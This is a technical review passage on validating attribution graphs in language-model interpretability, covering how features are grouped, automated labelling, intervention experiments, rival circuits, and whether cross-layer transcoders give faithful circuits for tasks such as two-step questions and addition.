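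Other groups are looser. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues put several kinds of feature into one group, including features for the name "Michael", for Michael Jordan, for other celebrities, and for Jordan together with unrelated things. Each contributes to the answer "basketball", but the finished diagram shows them as a single box.

Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. Their other criteria depend on the claim they want to illustrate. They may group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar connections. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Two careful analysts could therefore draw different diagrams from the same graph. Ameisen and colleagues leave readers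 to judge whether the groups make sense.

Grouping features by judgement can hide real differences between them. The researchers found that the features involved in addition have distinct jobs at different stages, but they could see this only because they could plot each feature exactly. They suspect that groups such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request" combine similarly specialised features. Suppressing a whole group would not reveal this, because the group can have the predicted effect even if some of its features do something else or nothing at all. Groups also make prompts harder to compare, because different features in a group may be active each time.

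The published diagrams usually show only part of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues often leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one that marks the prompt as a maths problem. They chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for. The completeness score of 0.70 in the table above is for a pruned graph, and a diagram with ten boxes may score much lower.

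### Hours of work for tens of words

In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that a text of tens of words takes a few hours of human effort to analyse, and suggested that AI assistance might help with longer texts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) estimates that annotation alone takes one to two hours per graph. At that rate, 1,000 graphs would take one person roughly six months to a year of full-time work. Several groups have since tried to automate the annotation.

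### Clustering neurons by their causes and effects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process from tracing to labels. It needs no transcoders because its graphs consist of the model's own MLP neurons, though the grouping method would also work with other units. It calculates two profiles for each neuron on each prompt. One records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token.

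The similarity of two neurons combines the similarity of their input profiles, $a$, with that of their output profiles, $c$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

Negative values of $a$ and $c$ count as zero. Suppose two neurons respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions, so that $a = 0.9$ and $c$ is negative and counts as 0. An ordinary average would give 0.45, but this formula gives 0, which makes the two neurons less likely to be grouped together. The researchers average the similarities over many prompts, then run a standard clustering algorithm and choose the number of groups by hand.

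They tested the clustering on questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 64 groups. When they applied k-means, a common clustering method, directly to the profiles, 10.3% of the neuron pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 0.0% for their own method. But their method scored only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 for how clearly the groups separate (k-means scored 0.02), so many neurons would fit almost as well in a neighbouring group.

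To label a group, one language model describes its profiles in words, and another tries to predict the profiles from the description. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Arora and colleagues compared the model's descriptions with one expert's on eight groups that people had already assembled for the Dallas question. The expert and the model scored almost the same for the inputs (0.78 and 0.77), but the model scored higher for the outputs (0.81 against 0.65). However, the model's score for each group was the best of 20 attempts, which gave it an advantage, and another language model did the scoring. With one expert and eight groups, the result is only enough to suggest that the model and the expert are roughly equal.

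The researchers also tested the groups by switching off 25 of them, one at a time, on the Dallas question. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Removing the group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", and removing "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%. Both effects fit the labels. For 22 of the other 23 groups, the probability stayed above 94%. On the problem 18 + 24, switching off or doubling any single group never changed the top answer. A small effect leaves a group's label untested, but it does not prove that the group is meaningless, because the model may have several routes to these answers.

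A harder test used a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous medical advice. In it, a user has five pills left over, has forgotten which to take and is in a hurry. Arora and colleagues sorted the relevant neurons into 20 groups and sampled 50 answers for each intervention. Without any intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful.

| Label of the group | Harmful answers, group switched off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
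|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |

The 13 neurons in "pills safety redirect" behave as the label suggests, and finding them without human analysis is an achievement. The last two labels, "medication safety deflection" and "safety refusal trigger", would mislead an analyst because both sound protective. Switching off the first group eliminated the harmful answers, and doubling the second more than doubled them. A group can therefore have a strong, reproducible effect that is the opposite of what its label suggests. The labels also seem unstable, since one group from the capitals study is called "Los Angeles California" in one table of the paper and "state tokens" in another.

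### Letting a language model sort the features

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method on transcoder graphs for Gemma-2-2B. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into groups, adds the remaining features in batches of 50, and merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

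They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read the description of a group and had to pick out the member of that group from ten feature descriptions. In another, it had to find the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features. Guessing would score 10% on the first test and 50% on the second.

| Who formed the groups | Features grouped per graph | Correct feature | Correct texts |
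|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 48.5 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The higher scores for picking features are weak evidence that the automatic groups are better. GPT-5 mini sorted the features by their descriptions, so the descriptions within a group resemble one another. People may group features with dissimilar descriptions because they play the same role on the prompt, which lowers their scores on this test. The results hardly differ on the test with texts, which is fairer. Neither test measures whether the groups reflect how the model reached its answer.

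For this, Patel and colleagues used 100 two-step questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. Their method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two others the features were present but the method missed them, and in one the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the intermediate groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. This is good evidence for those groups but not for the others in the same graphs, and the researchers knew in advance which step to look for.

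The method ignores where features sit in the model and how they are connected, although human analysts rely on both. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. GPT-5 mini works from example texts, so it can also confuse "6 + 9" with "the sum ends in 5". Patel and colleagues mention a different approach by Birardi and Paulo, who use a language model to write new prompts related to the original and group features by when they are active on those prompts. New prompts could in principle distinguish between two labels that both fit all the existing examples.

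Automated labelling is inexpensive, but people still have to judge which labels to believe. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, which at 5 cents each would cost about $50. They kept the graphs small by using a pruning threshold of 0.4. In the acronym example, completeness had already dropped to 0.58 at the higher threshold of 0.7. Another language model rated how interesting the graphs were and selected ten, of which the researchers found two worth presenting.

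One of these came from the snippet "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph contained groups related to rivers, although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that it had already planned to name the river. But "fork" is a common word for a branch of a river, so the river features may only have helped to produce that word, and the labels fit both explanations.

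## Testing a traced circuit on the original model

A labelled graph is a hypothesis about the original model, based on a model that imitates it. To test it, researchers change something inside the original model and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the predictions were fairly accurate over a few layers and much less accurate over many. Even when a test succeeds, several different circuits can still explain the result.

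### Why matching outputs are not enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem using a tiny system whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals the input, and either part alone is enough to produce it.

An analyst could explain this system with a circuit that contains only A, because the output stays correct with B switched off. But a circuit that contains only B works equally well, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help because both are the same size. To tell them apart, the analyst has to intervene on single parts. These are the outputs when the input is 1:

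| Intervention | Real system | Circuit with only A | Circuit with only B | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts matches the real system in every row. Switching off only A could not exclude the circuit with only B, because an intervention rules out only explanations that predict a different result. The real system's output also doesn't change when only one part is off, although both belong to the mechanism.

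A replacement model poses the same problem on a much larger scale. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how closely the replacement's way of computing its results matches the original's. They measure it by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. They point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function and go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that varied training data and the need to imitate every layer, not just the final output, make this less likely, but they can't guarantee it.

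Shabalin and Piotrowski found signs of such a difference in the Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 3. They compared how a real MLP layer and its transcoder would respond to small changes in input. In late layers, the transcoders matched the real response less well than a selection of the layer's own neurons did, scoring 0.1 to 0.2 lower on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

### Changing a feature in the original model

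The original model has no transcoder features to switch off. Researchers instead change the outputs of its MLP layers by the amount that a feature is supposed to contribute. Ameisen and colleagues do this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a feature $s$, a range of layers and a steering factor $M$, then calculate a new MLP output for each layer in the range:

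$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\, a_s\, d_s^{\ell}$$

3. They run the model again with these outputs fixed. After the last layer in the range, the remaining MLP layers compute their outputs as usual.
4. They measure how the activations of other features and the probabilities of the output tokens have changed.

As before, $a_s$ is the feature's activation and $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature's contribution, and −1 reverses it.

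Constrained patching calculates all the new outputs at the start. It would be simpler to run the model normally and add the change at each layer, but this could count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes at layers 2 and 3, and layer 3 of the original model partly reacts to layer 2. Changing layer 2 would then already change layer 3, and the separate change at layer 3 would be added to that.

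The drawback is that MLP layers inside the range cannot react to the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recalculates the features in the range so that they can react. It captures more of the intervention's effects, but errors build up because the transcoder repeatedly translates back and forth. It also tests individual connections less precisely.

### The acronym test

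The 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right position in the acronym. These promote "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which promote the output.

Ameisen and colleagues reversed one feature group at a time by multiplying it by −1. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for that word's first letter. The "say DA_" group weakened when they reversed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as it should if it combines the two letters.

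Reversing the "say _A" group had only a minor effect on the output. The researchers attribute this to the group having only one feature, whereas "say D_" has six, and to its influencing the output through the "say DA_" group. They saw an effect when they used a factor of −5. Their explanation is plausible, but the prediction becomes hard to refute if an analyst can keep increasing the strength until an effect appears.

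In an experiment with addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, these predictions were right about the circuit's separate paths but did not reliably give the exact answer. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to 8, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

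### Results across many features

These cases were chosen by hand, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's total influence over all paths in the graph predicted the size of the change better than its direct connection to the output did, and both were better predictors than its activation.

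A feature's direct connection to the output can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) steered a model's activations towards a concept and measured how often the model detected the steering. Switching off the 200 transcoder features that most directly promoted the answer "Yes" made no measurable difference. Switching off fewer than 200 features that directly pushed against "Yes" reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

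Ameisen and colleagues then tested influence between features, again on 20 prompts. They switched off each feature across three layers, starting with its own, and measured the effect on later features. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The graphs were therefore fairly good at identifying which effects would be larger, but the correlation does not show that they predicted the sizes correctly. It does not test the direction of the effects either, because the researchers used absolute values, so a feature predicted to strengthen another could raise the correlation even if it weakened it.

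The most demanding test compared the local replacement model with the original after the same change, using all the later activations rather than selected features. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The normalised squared error was about 0.4. These two figures fit together. If the effects $o$ in the original and $r$ in the replacement are equally long, then

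$$\frac{\| o - r \|^2}{\| o \|^2} = 2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

A typical effect one layer later thus seems to be about the right size but to point roughly 37 degrees away from the true direction. (Both figures are averages, so this is only a rough picture.)

The discrepancy grew with every layer. The directions diverged gradually, but the sizes became badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the sizes go wrong because the local replacement model keeps its normalisation denominators fixed, while the original model adjusts them when the residual stream changes. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results for direction.

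Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they had lower reconstruction error and better replacement scores. A larger dictionary therefore does not reliably make a graph more faithful to the original model. A claim about a feature's effect ten layers later therefore also needs its own test, even if the neighbouring connections look sound.

Training directly for faithfulness might help. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains sparse adapters to imitate the MLP layers of a target model, with an additional training goal called a bridging loss. Without this loss, the internal states still matched closely, but replacing some of the target's layers with adapter layers disturbed its predictions much more.

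### Which parts of the test are hard to fail

Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C → output, and a researcher suppresses feature A. The weight of the connection from A to B is the effect of A's vector on B's score, with attention fixed. Suppressing A reduces the amount of that vector in the residual stream, so B will weaken almost automatically, and is guaranteed to if the patching range ends at B's layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the informative part is whether C and the output also change, because those effects depend on how the original model's layers react. Their correlation of 0.72 includes both these indirect effects and the direct ones, without separating them.

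The range of layers in which the intervention is applied also affects the result. A short range misses whatever the feature writes in later layers, while a long range prevents more of the model from reacting. If the range covered every layer, the experiment would test nothing. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and above, so the researchers expected the effect to shrink once the range extended into those layers. They typically tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, which is reasonable for finding where a feature acts but exaggerates how well a typical intervention works.

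Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output meaningfully, so Ameisen and colleagues set them to negative values. When they added a feature from another prompt, they often made it much stronger than it normally gets. They suspect that such large changes are necessary because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. But transcoder features never have negative activations, so a negative value puts the model in a state the feature could not normally produce. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and an error tolerance. It only accepts changes to a concept within the range of values observed for it, a requirement that many steering experiments would fail.

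Most experiments also change a whole group of features at once and only check whether other groups become more or less active, while a graph makes much more detailed predictions about every feature at every layer. The researchers freeze attention in both the graph and the experiment, so neither would show whether "National" helps to produce "DAG" by changing where the model attends, as they suspect it does.

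Ameisen and colleagues present their graphs as a source of hypotheses and conclude that their circuit descriptions may be "mechanistically accurate at a very coarse level". The evidence supports that conclusion. There is good evidence that the main groups in the published cases influence the output, but much weaker evidence for the individual connections between them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is more critical. It argues that an attribution graph explains the substitute model first, and that judging the substitute by its outputs cannot separate two mechanisms that always produce the same output. However, it concedes that interventions on the original model provide evidence that is partly independent of the substitute. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the production model itself answered "Sacramento". If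 the substitute misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that did not appear in the original model.

### Rival circuits that pass the same tests

Researchers who look for the circuit behind a whole task usually want it to reproduce the behaviour (faithfulness), include everything relevant (completeness) and contain nothing superfluous (minimality). *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses these criteria. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

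The review also describes causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. For example, if only the state matters after a certain point in the Dallas question, activations from a prompt about Houston should still lead to "Austin". Benchmarks such as MIB combine faithfulness scores from many tasks to compare circuit-finding methods.

Several circuits can meet such criteria. In small networks trained to compute a simple logical function, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many circuits that performed the task perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Two circuits achieved perfect accuracy at working out from a sentence which of two people received something, but they shared only 4.1% of their combined connections.

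*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the circuit found depends on the analyst's choices. Mahale searched for the circuit behind the same task in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a usable circuit, 47.9% located the behaviour mainly in early layers and 43.6% in late layers, partly because the circuits differed greatly in size. Among circuits of equal size, two combinations disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the circuits did contain real information. Even so, two competent analysts using different settings could easily have reached opposite conclusions.

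These studies used circuits of neurons or larger components, not transcoder features, and mostly judged a circuit by removing everything else. Circuit tracing leaves the rest of the model in place, so the studies' figures do not directly apply to it. The experiments in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) are more similar to circuit tracing because they changed small groups of neurons inside models that otherwise ran normally.

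Yavuz used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", to which the answer is Scar. He selected 12 neurons and gave them the values they have when the model answers only the first step, to which the answer is Simba. Across three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never had this effect. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the preference.

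Yavuz found such non-overlapping subsets more often when the model's confidence in its original answer was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was high (4 of 13), though he chose the threshold after seeing some of the data. If the model is close to changing its answer, many different small interventions will be enough to change it. A changed answer then shows that a subset can affect the outcome, but not that the model relies on that subset.

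Rival circuits need not contradict each other. In the example with A and B, both small circuits are parts of one mechanism with a built-in backup. When rivals do conflict, further experiments may distinguish them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes pairs of systems that behave identically but work differently inside, and for every pair another recording or intervention revealed the difference. The critics are right that the usual tests do not rule out rival circuits, but this is a reason to design experiments that distinguish specific rivals rather than to dismiss interventions.

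### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A score for comparing circuits is useful only if it ranks the better circuit higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested one such score on pairs of equally large circuits for four tasks in language models. To score a circuit, they replaced the values of everything outside it with values from other prompts, then measured how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then checked which circuit in each pair more often gave the same answers as the full model on new prompts.

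The score was higher for the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits. It also depended on how the rest of the model was switched off. In a separate test with deliberately altered circuits for comparing years, the error rate was 4.4% when values from other prompts replaced the rest of the model's activations and 53.4% when zeros did.

Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the test conditions. Components in a circuit normally receive input from the rest of the model, and they may behave differently when that input is replaced. A circuit can therefore score well because it works with the artificial input. When the researchers restored some of the normal signals in 100 selected cases, the higher score moved to the better circuit in 96 of them. Their definition of the better circuit also relied on values from other prompts, so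 it is not an independent measure of the true mechanism. Still, a small difference in faithfulness scores is a weak reason to choose one circuit over another.

### What a convincing validation would report

Researchers should fix their predictions before the experiment, including which features should not change. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* did something similar, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains. It counted a model as planning a rhyme only if the model represented the word before writing it and that representation affected whether the word appeared, and either condition could have failed.

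Researchers should report results for every layer range and steering factor they tried, including a factor of zero, not just the combination with the largest effect. They should list indirect effects separately from direct ones and give their direction and size. Repeating the main experiments with attention free to change would show whether the conclusion depends on freezing it.

Changing random features from the same layers is a necessary control, but it isn't enough. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal reduced a model's preference for the correct capital by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons their values from questions about other countries also made almost no difference. They supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and the experiment found no evidence that they carried information about the particular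 country. A validation should therefore also test values from comparable prompts. The California swap was convincing because general damage to the model would not have produced the capital of the substituted state.

Yavuz also recommends reporting how strongly the model preferred its original answer and how many smaller groups have the same effect. For experiments with sparse autoencoders, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) adds a control that passes the activations through the autoencoder without editing any feature. This separates the effect of the edit from the effect of the reconstruction error.

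Readers need to know how many prompts and interventions the researchers tried and how many failed. Researchers often choose the next experiment after seeing the result of the last, which can make ordinary estimates misleading. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers uncertainty estimates that stay valid when researchers work this way. These would help readers judge whether a correlation such as 0.72, measured on 20 prompts, is likely to hold on other prompts.

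## Comparing traces with mechanisms that are already known

For most prompts, nobody knows how the model reached its answer, so there is nothing to check a graph against. The exceptions are tiny networks whose weights researchers set by hand and a few tasks, such as addition, that several groups have studied with different methods. In these cases, cross-layer transcoders find many parts of the known mechanism, but they can skip intermediate steps, and their training encourages this.

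### How two steps become one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network with four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. The network has to determine whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Four neurons in the first layer compare the pairs:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

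ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. A single neuron in the second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

The answer $i$ is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The second neuron takes only the results of the first step as input, so the network cannot compute the answer without them.

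The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features, because its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly. Only eight of these features were used, and together they worked as a lookup table. Four represented the four input combinations whose answer is yes, and each of the other four detected a pair of equal inputs and cancelled the corresponding intermediate result.

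A graph built from this CLT would lead straight from the inputs to the answer. It would contain no error nodes, so its replacement score would be perfect. Yet it would show the wrong mechanism, because switching off the second-layer neuron in the original network destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) cannot take this shortcut, because only second-layer features can write to the second layer's output. When the researchers trained PLTs on the same network, the second-layer transcoder read the intermediate results and became active only when both pairs differed, as the real neuron does.

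### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

Counting active features shows what the CLT gains. Two different sets of features can reproduce the network perfectly on all 16 inputs. One has a feature for each of the network's five neurons. The other is a lookup table, simpler than the one the CLT learned, with a separate first-layer feature for each of the 12 inputs on which any neuron is active.

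| Type of input | Number of inputs | Active features, copy of the real circuit | Active features, lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Each clearly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the training loss. The lookup table therefore lowers the average penalty from about $1.25\lambda$ to $0.75\lambda$, and the reconstruction loss is zero either way.

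The features in the lookup table have to write to both layers, but this adds little to the penalty. The penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's vectors joined end to end, which for $N$ vectors of equal length is only $\sqrt{N}$ times the length of one. The penalty for four such vectors is therefore at most twice the penalty for one, and less once the $\tanh$ function has levelled off. A TopK CLT counts only active features, so additional vectors add no penalty.

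A lookup table is a problem because it gives the right answer only on the inputs used in training. Suppose the inputs are 0.6, −0.6, 1 and −1. The real network computes $e = 0.2$ and $g = 1$, so $i = 0.2$. In the lookup table, the feature for the nearest training input (1, −1, 1, −1) could have the score $a - b + c - d$ and a threshold of 3. Its score is 4 on that training input and 3.2 here, so it stays active and writes 0.8, four times the correct value.

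The example is extreme in having only 16 inputs, which are easy to memorise. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be impractical for a language model, which has vastly more possible inputs. The toy model shows that the training goal can favour a false circuit, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Signs of the shortcut in language models

The project began as a one-week research sprint, and the machine-learning conference ICML later listed it for 2026. Its evidence from real language models is preliminary.

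The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, keeping the training otherwise the same. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer, so GPT-2's activations alone don't explain the imbalance.

For several dozen prompts on Gemma-2-2B, features in the first two layers supplied nearly all of the contributions in graphs from a publicly available cross-layer transcoder (CLT). In graphs from Google's per-layer transcoders, the contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers. This difference fits the shortcut explanation, but it would also appear if the CLT only merged repeated copies of the same feature. When a feature writes to ten layers, the CLT graph assigns all of its contributions to the layer where it first becomes active.

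The most specific evidence concerns the MIT License, a widely used software licence that contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. The PLT graph has one group of features that promotes forms of "sell" and another that responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. In the CLT graph, the researchers found a feature for "sell" but no counterpart to the verb-list features, and most paths led directly back to the first two layers. An analyst with the PLT graph would conclude that general grammar helps to produce the word, whereas the CLT graph would suggest that the model is simply reciting the licence.

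To test whether the verb-list features were specific to the licence, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs. The features were active where expected in 11 of these prompts, and they were not active in any of 20 control prompts. Setting the features to moderately negative values made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented.

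The CLT seems to have missed a step that Gemma uses, though the researchers say that the CLT could be right about this prompt. Whether the sparsity penalty was responsible is less clear, since any dictionary has gaps and the two sets of transcoders came from different training runs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the problem in the weights of two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to layers other than its own, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections misrepresent the model. But a feature that several layers really do compute together would not resemble a single neuron either, so the result is also consistent with the connections being accurate.

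### When a shorter chain is an improvement

The ability to write to many layers also makes CLT graphs readable. For the analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen in the section on training, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length from prompt to output of 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

Much of this difference comes from merging cases of amplification, in which successive layers add more of the same information. Merging the chain of Copenhagen features loses little if the features only amplify.

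But in the PLT graph for this prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other through the following layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it. The PLT graph alone can't establish whether the model does, because PLTs are also imitations of it.

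Lange and colleagues propose a test to distinguish amplification from real intermediate steps. A researcher blocks what one layer passes to the next and checks whether the behaviour survives. The behaviour should survive if several layers contribute the same information independently, and break down if a later layer transforms an earlier result into something new. A later layer that writes in a clearly different direction from the earlier one also suggests a real intermediate step.

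CLT training can favour skipping steps, so finding an intermediate step in a CLT graph is stronger evidence that the model uses it than not finding one is that the model doesn't. In the Dallas question, the Texas features still appeared in the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the California swap supported their role. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is harder to interpret. It may be a memorised association, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest, but it could also be part of the two-step route with the Texas step skipped.

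### Addition as a lookup table

Addition is useful for comparison because other researchers have studied it through neurons and the geometry of number representations. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59 in Haiku, the first features each respond to a number's exact value, its approximate size or its last digit alone. These features activate lookup-table features, which respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

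The lookup-table features then activate features for properties of the sum. One path establishes that the sum ends in 5, while others establish that it is near 92. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the paths favour the correct answer.

There is a mathematical reason for the lookup step. Before its threshold, the score of a feature that reads two numbers $x$ and $y$ is a sum of two parts, $u(x) + v(y)$. Therefore

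$$[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]$$

If a feature is active whenever the sum is 5, both scores on the left must exceed its threshold, so at least one score on the right must exceed it too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6. No feature can therefore detect a sum of 5 in a single step, but one feature can detect 1 + 4, another can detect 2 + 3, and a later feature can respond to either.

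Ameisen and colleagues found this arrangement in the CLT's weights, where features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". They argue that the constraint comes from the design of both the model and the CLT. If so, the original model also needs some intermediate step, though not necessarily this one. They also note that Nikankin and colleagues had already found a similar "bag of heuristics" when studying neurons, which combines rough size with rules about digits.

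### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the vectors that represent numbers and arrived at a different description. According to Ameisen and colleagues, they found that these vectors contain a number's size and its position in repeating cycles of length 2, 5, 10 and 100. For a cycle of length $T$, such a code for the number $n$ can take the form

$$\left(n,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

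As $n$ grows, this point moves forward and around a circle, tracing a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add numbers by adding their angles on the circle, which they call the "Clock" algorithm. In the cycle of length 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so a number ending in 6 is at 216 degrees and a number ending in 9 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only the components of the vectors that form the helix, the model could still do much of the task.

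Rotating a clock hand and consulting a table sound like different mechanisms, but a lookup-table feature can get its input from the helix. Consider the score

$$\cos\frac{2\pi (x - 6)}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi (y - 9)}{10}$$

A feature can compute this directly, because each term is a weighted sum of the sine and cosine in the code. The score is 2 when $x$ ends in 6 and $y$ ends in 9, and at most about 1.81 for any other pair of last digits. A threshold of 1.9 therefore gives exactly the "6 + 9" feature. A hundred such features would cover every pair of last digits.

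Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to combine the two kinds of representation in another task, deciding where to break lines in text of a fixed width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that it represents the number of characters in the line along a curve, with families of features that each cover a section. The curve also helps to explain how attention heads process the count, because they "twist" the curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B, where an idealised helix is a good but incomplete fit, accounting for 69% of the variation.

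Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the model's own neurons often show the same divisions as the features, which is evidence that the features are not merely a by-product of transcoder training. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight clear line-position features in one layer closely followed the activity of a single neuron.

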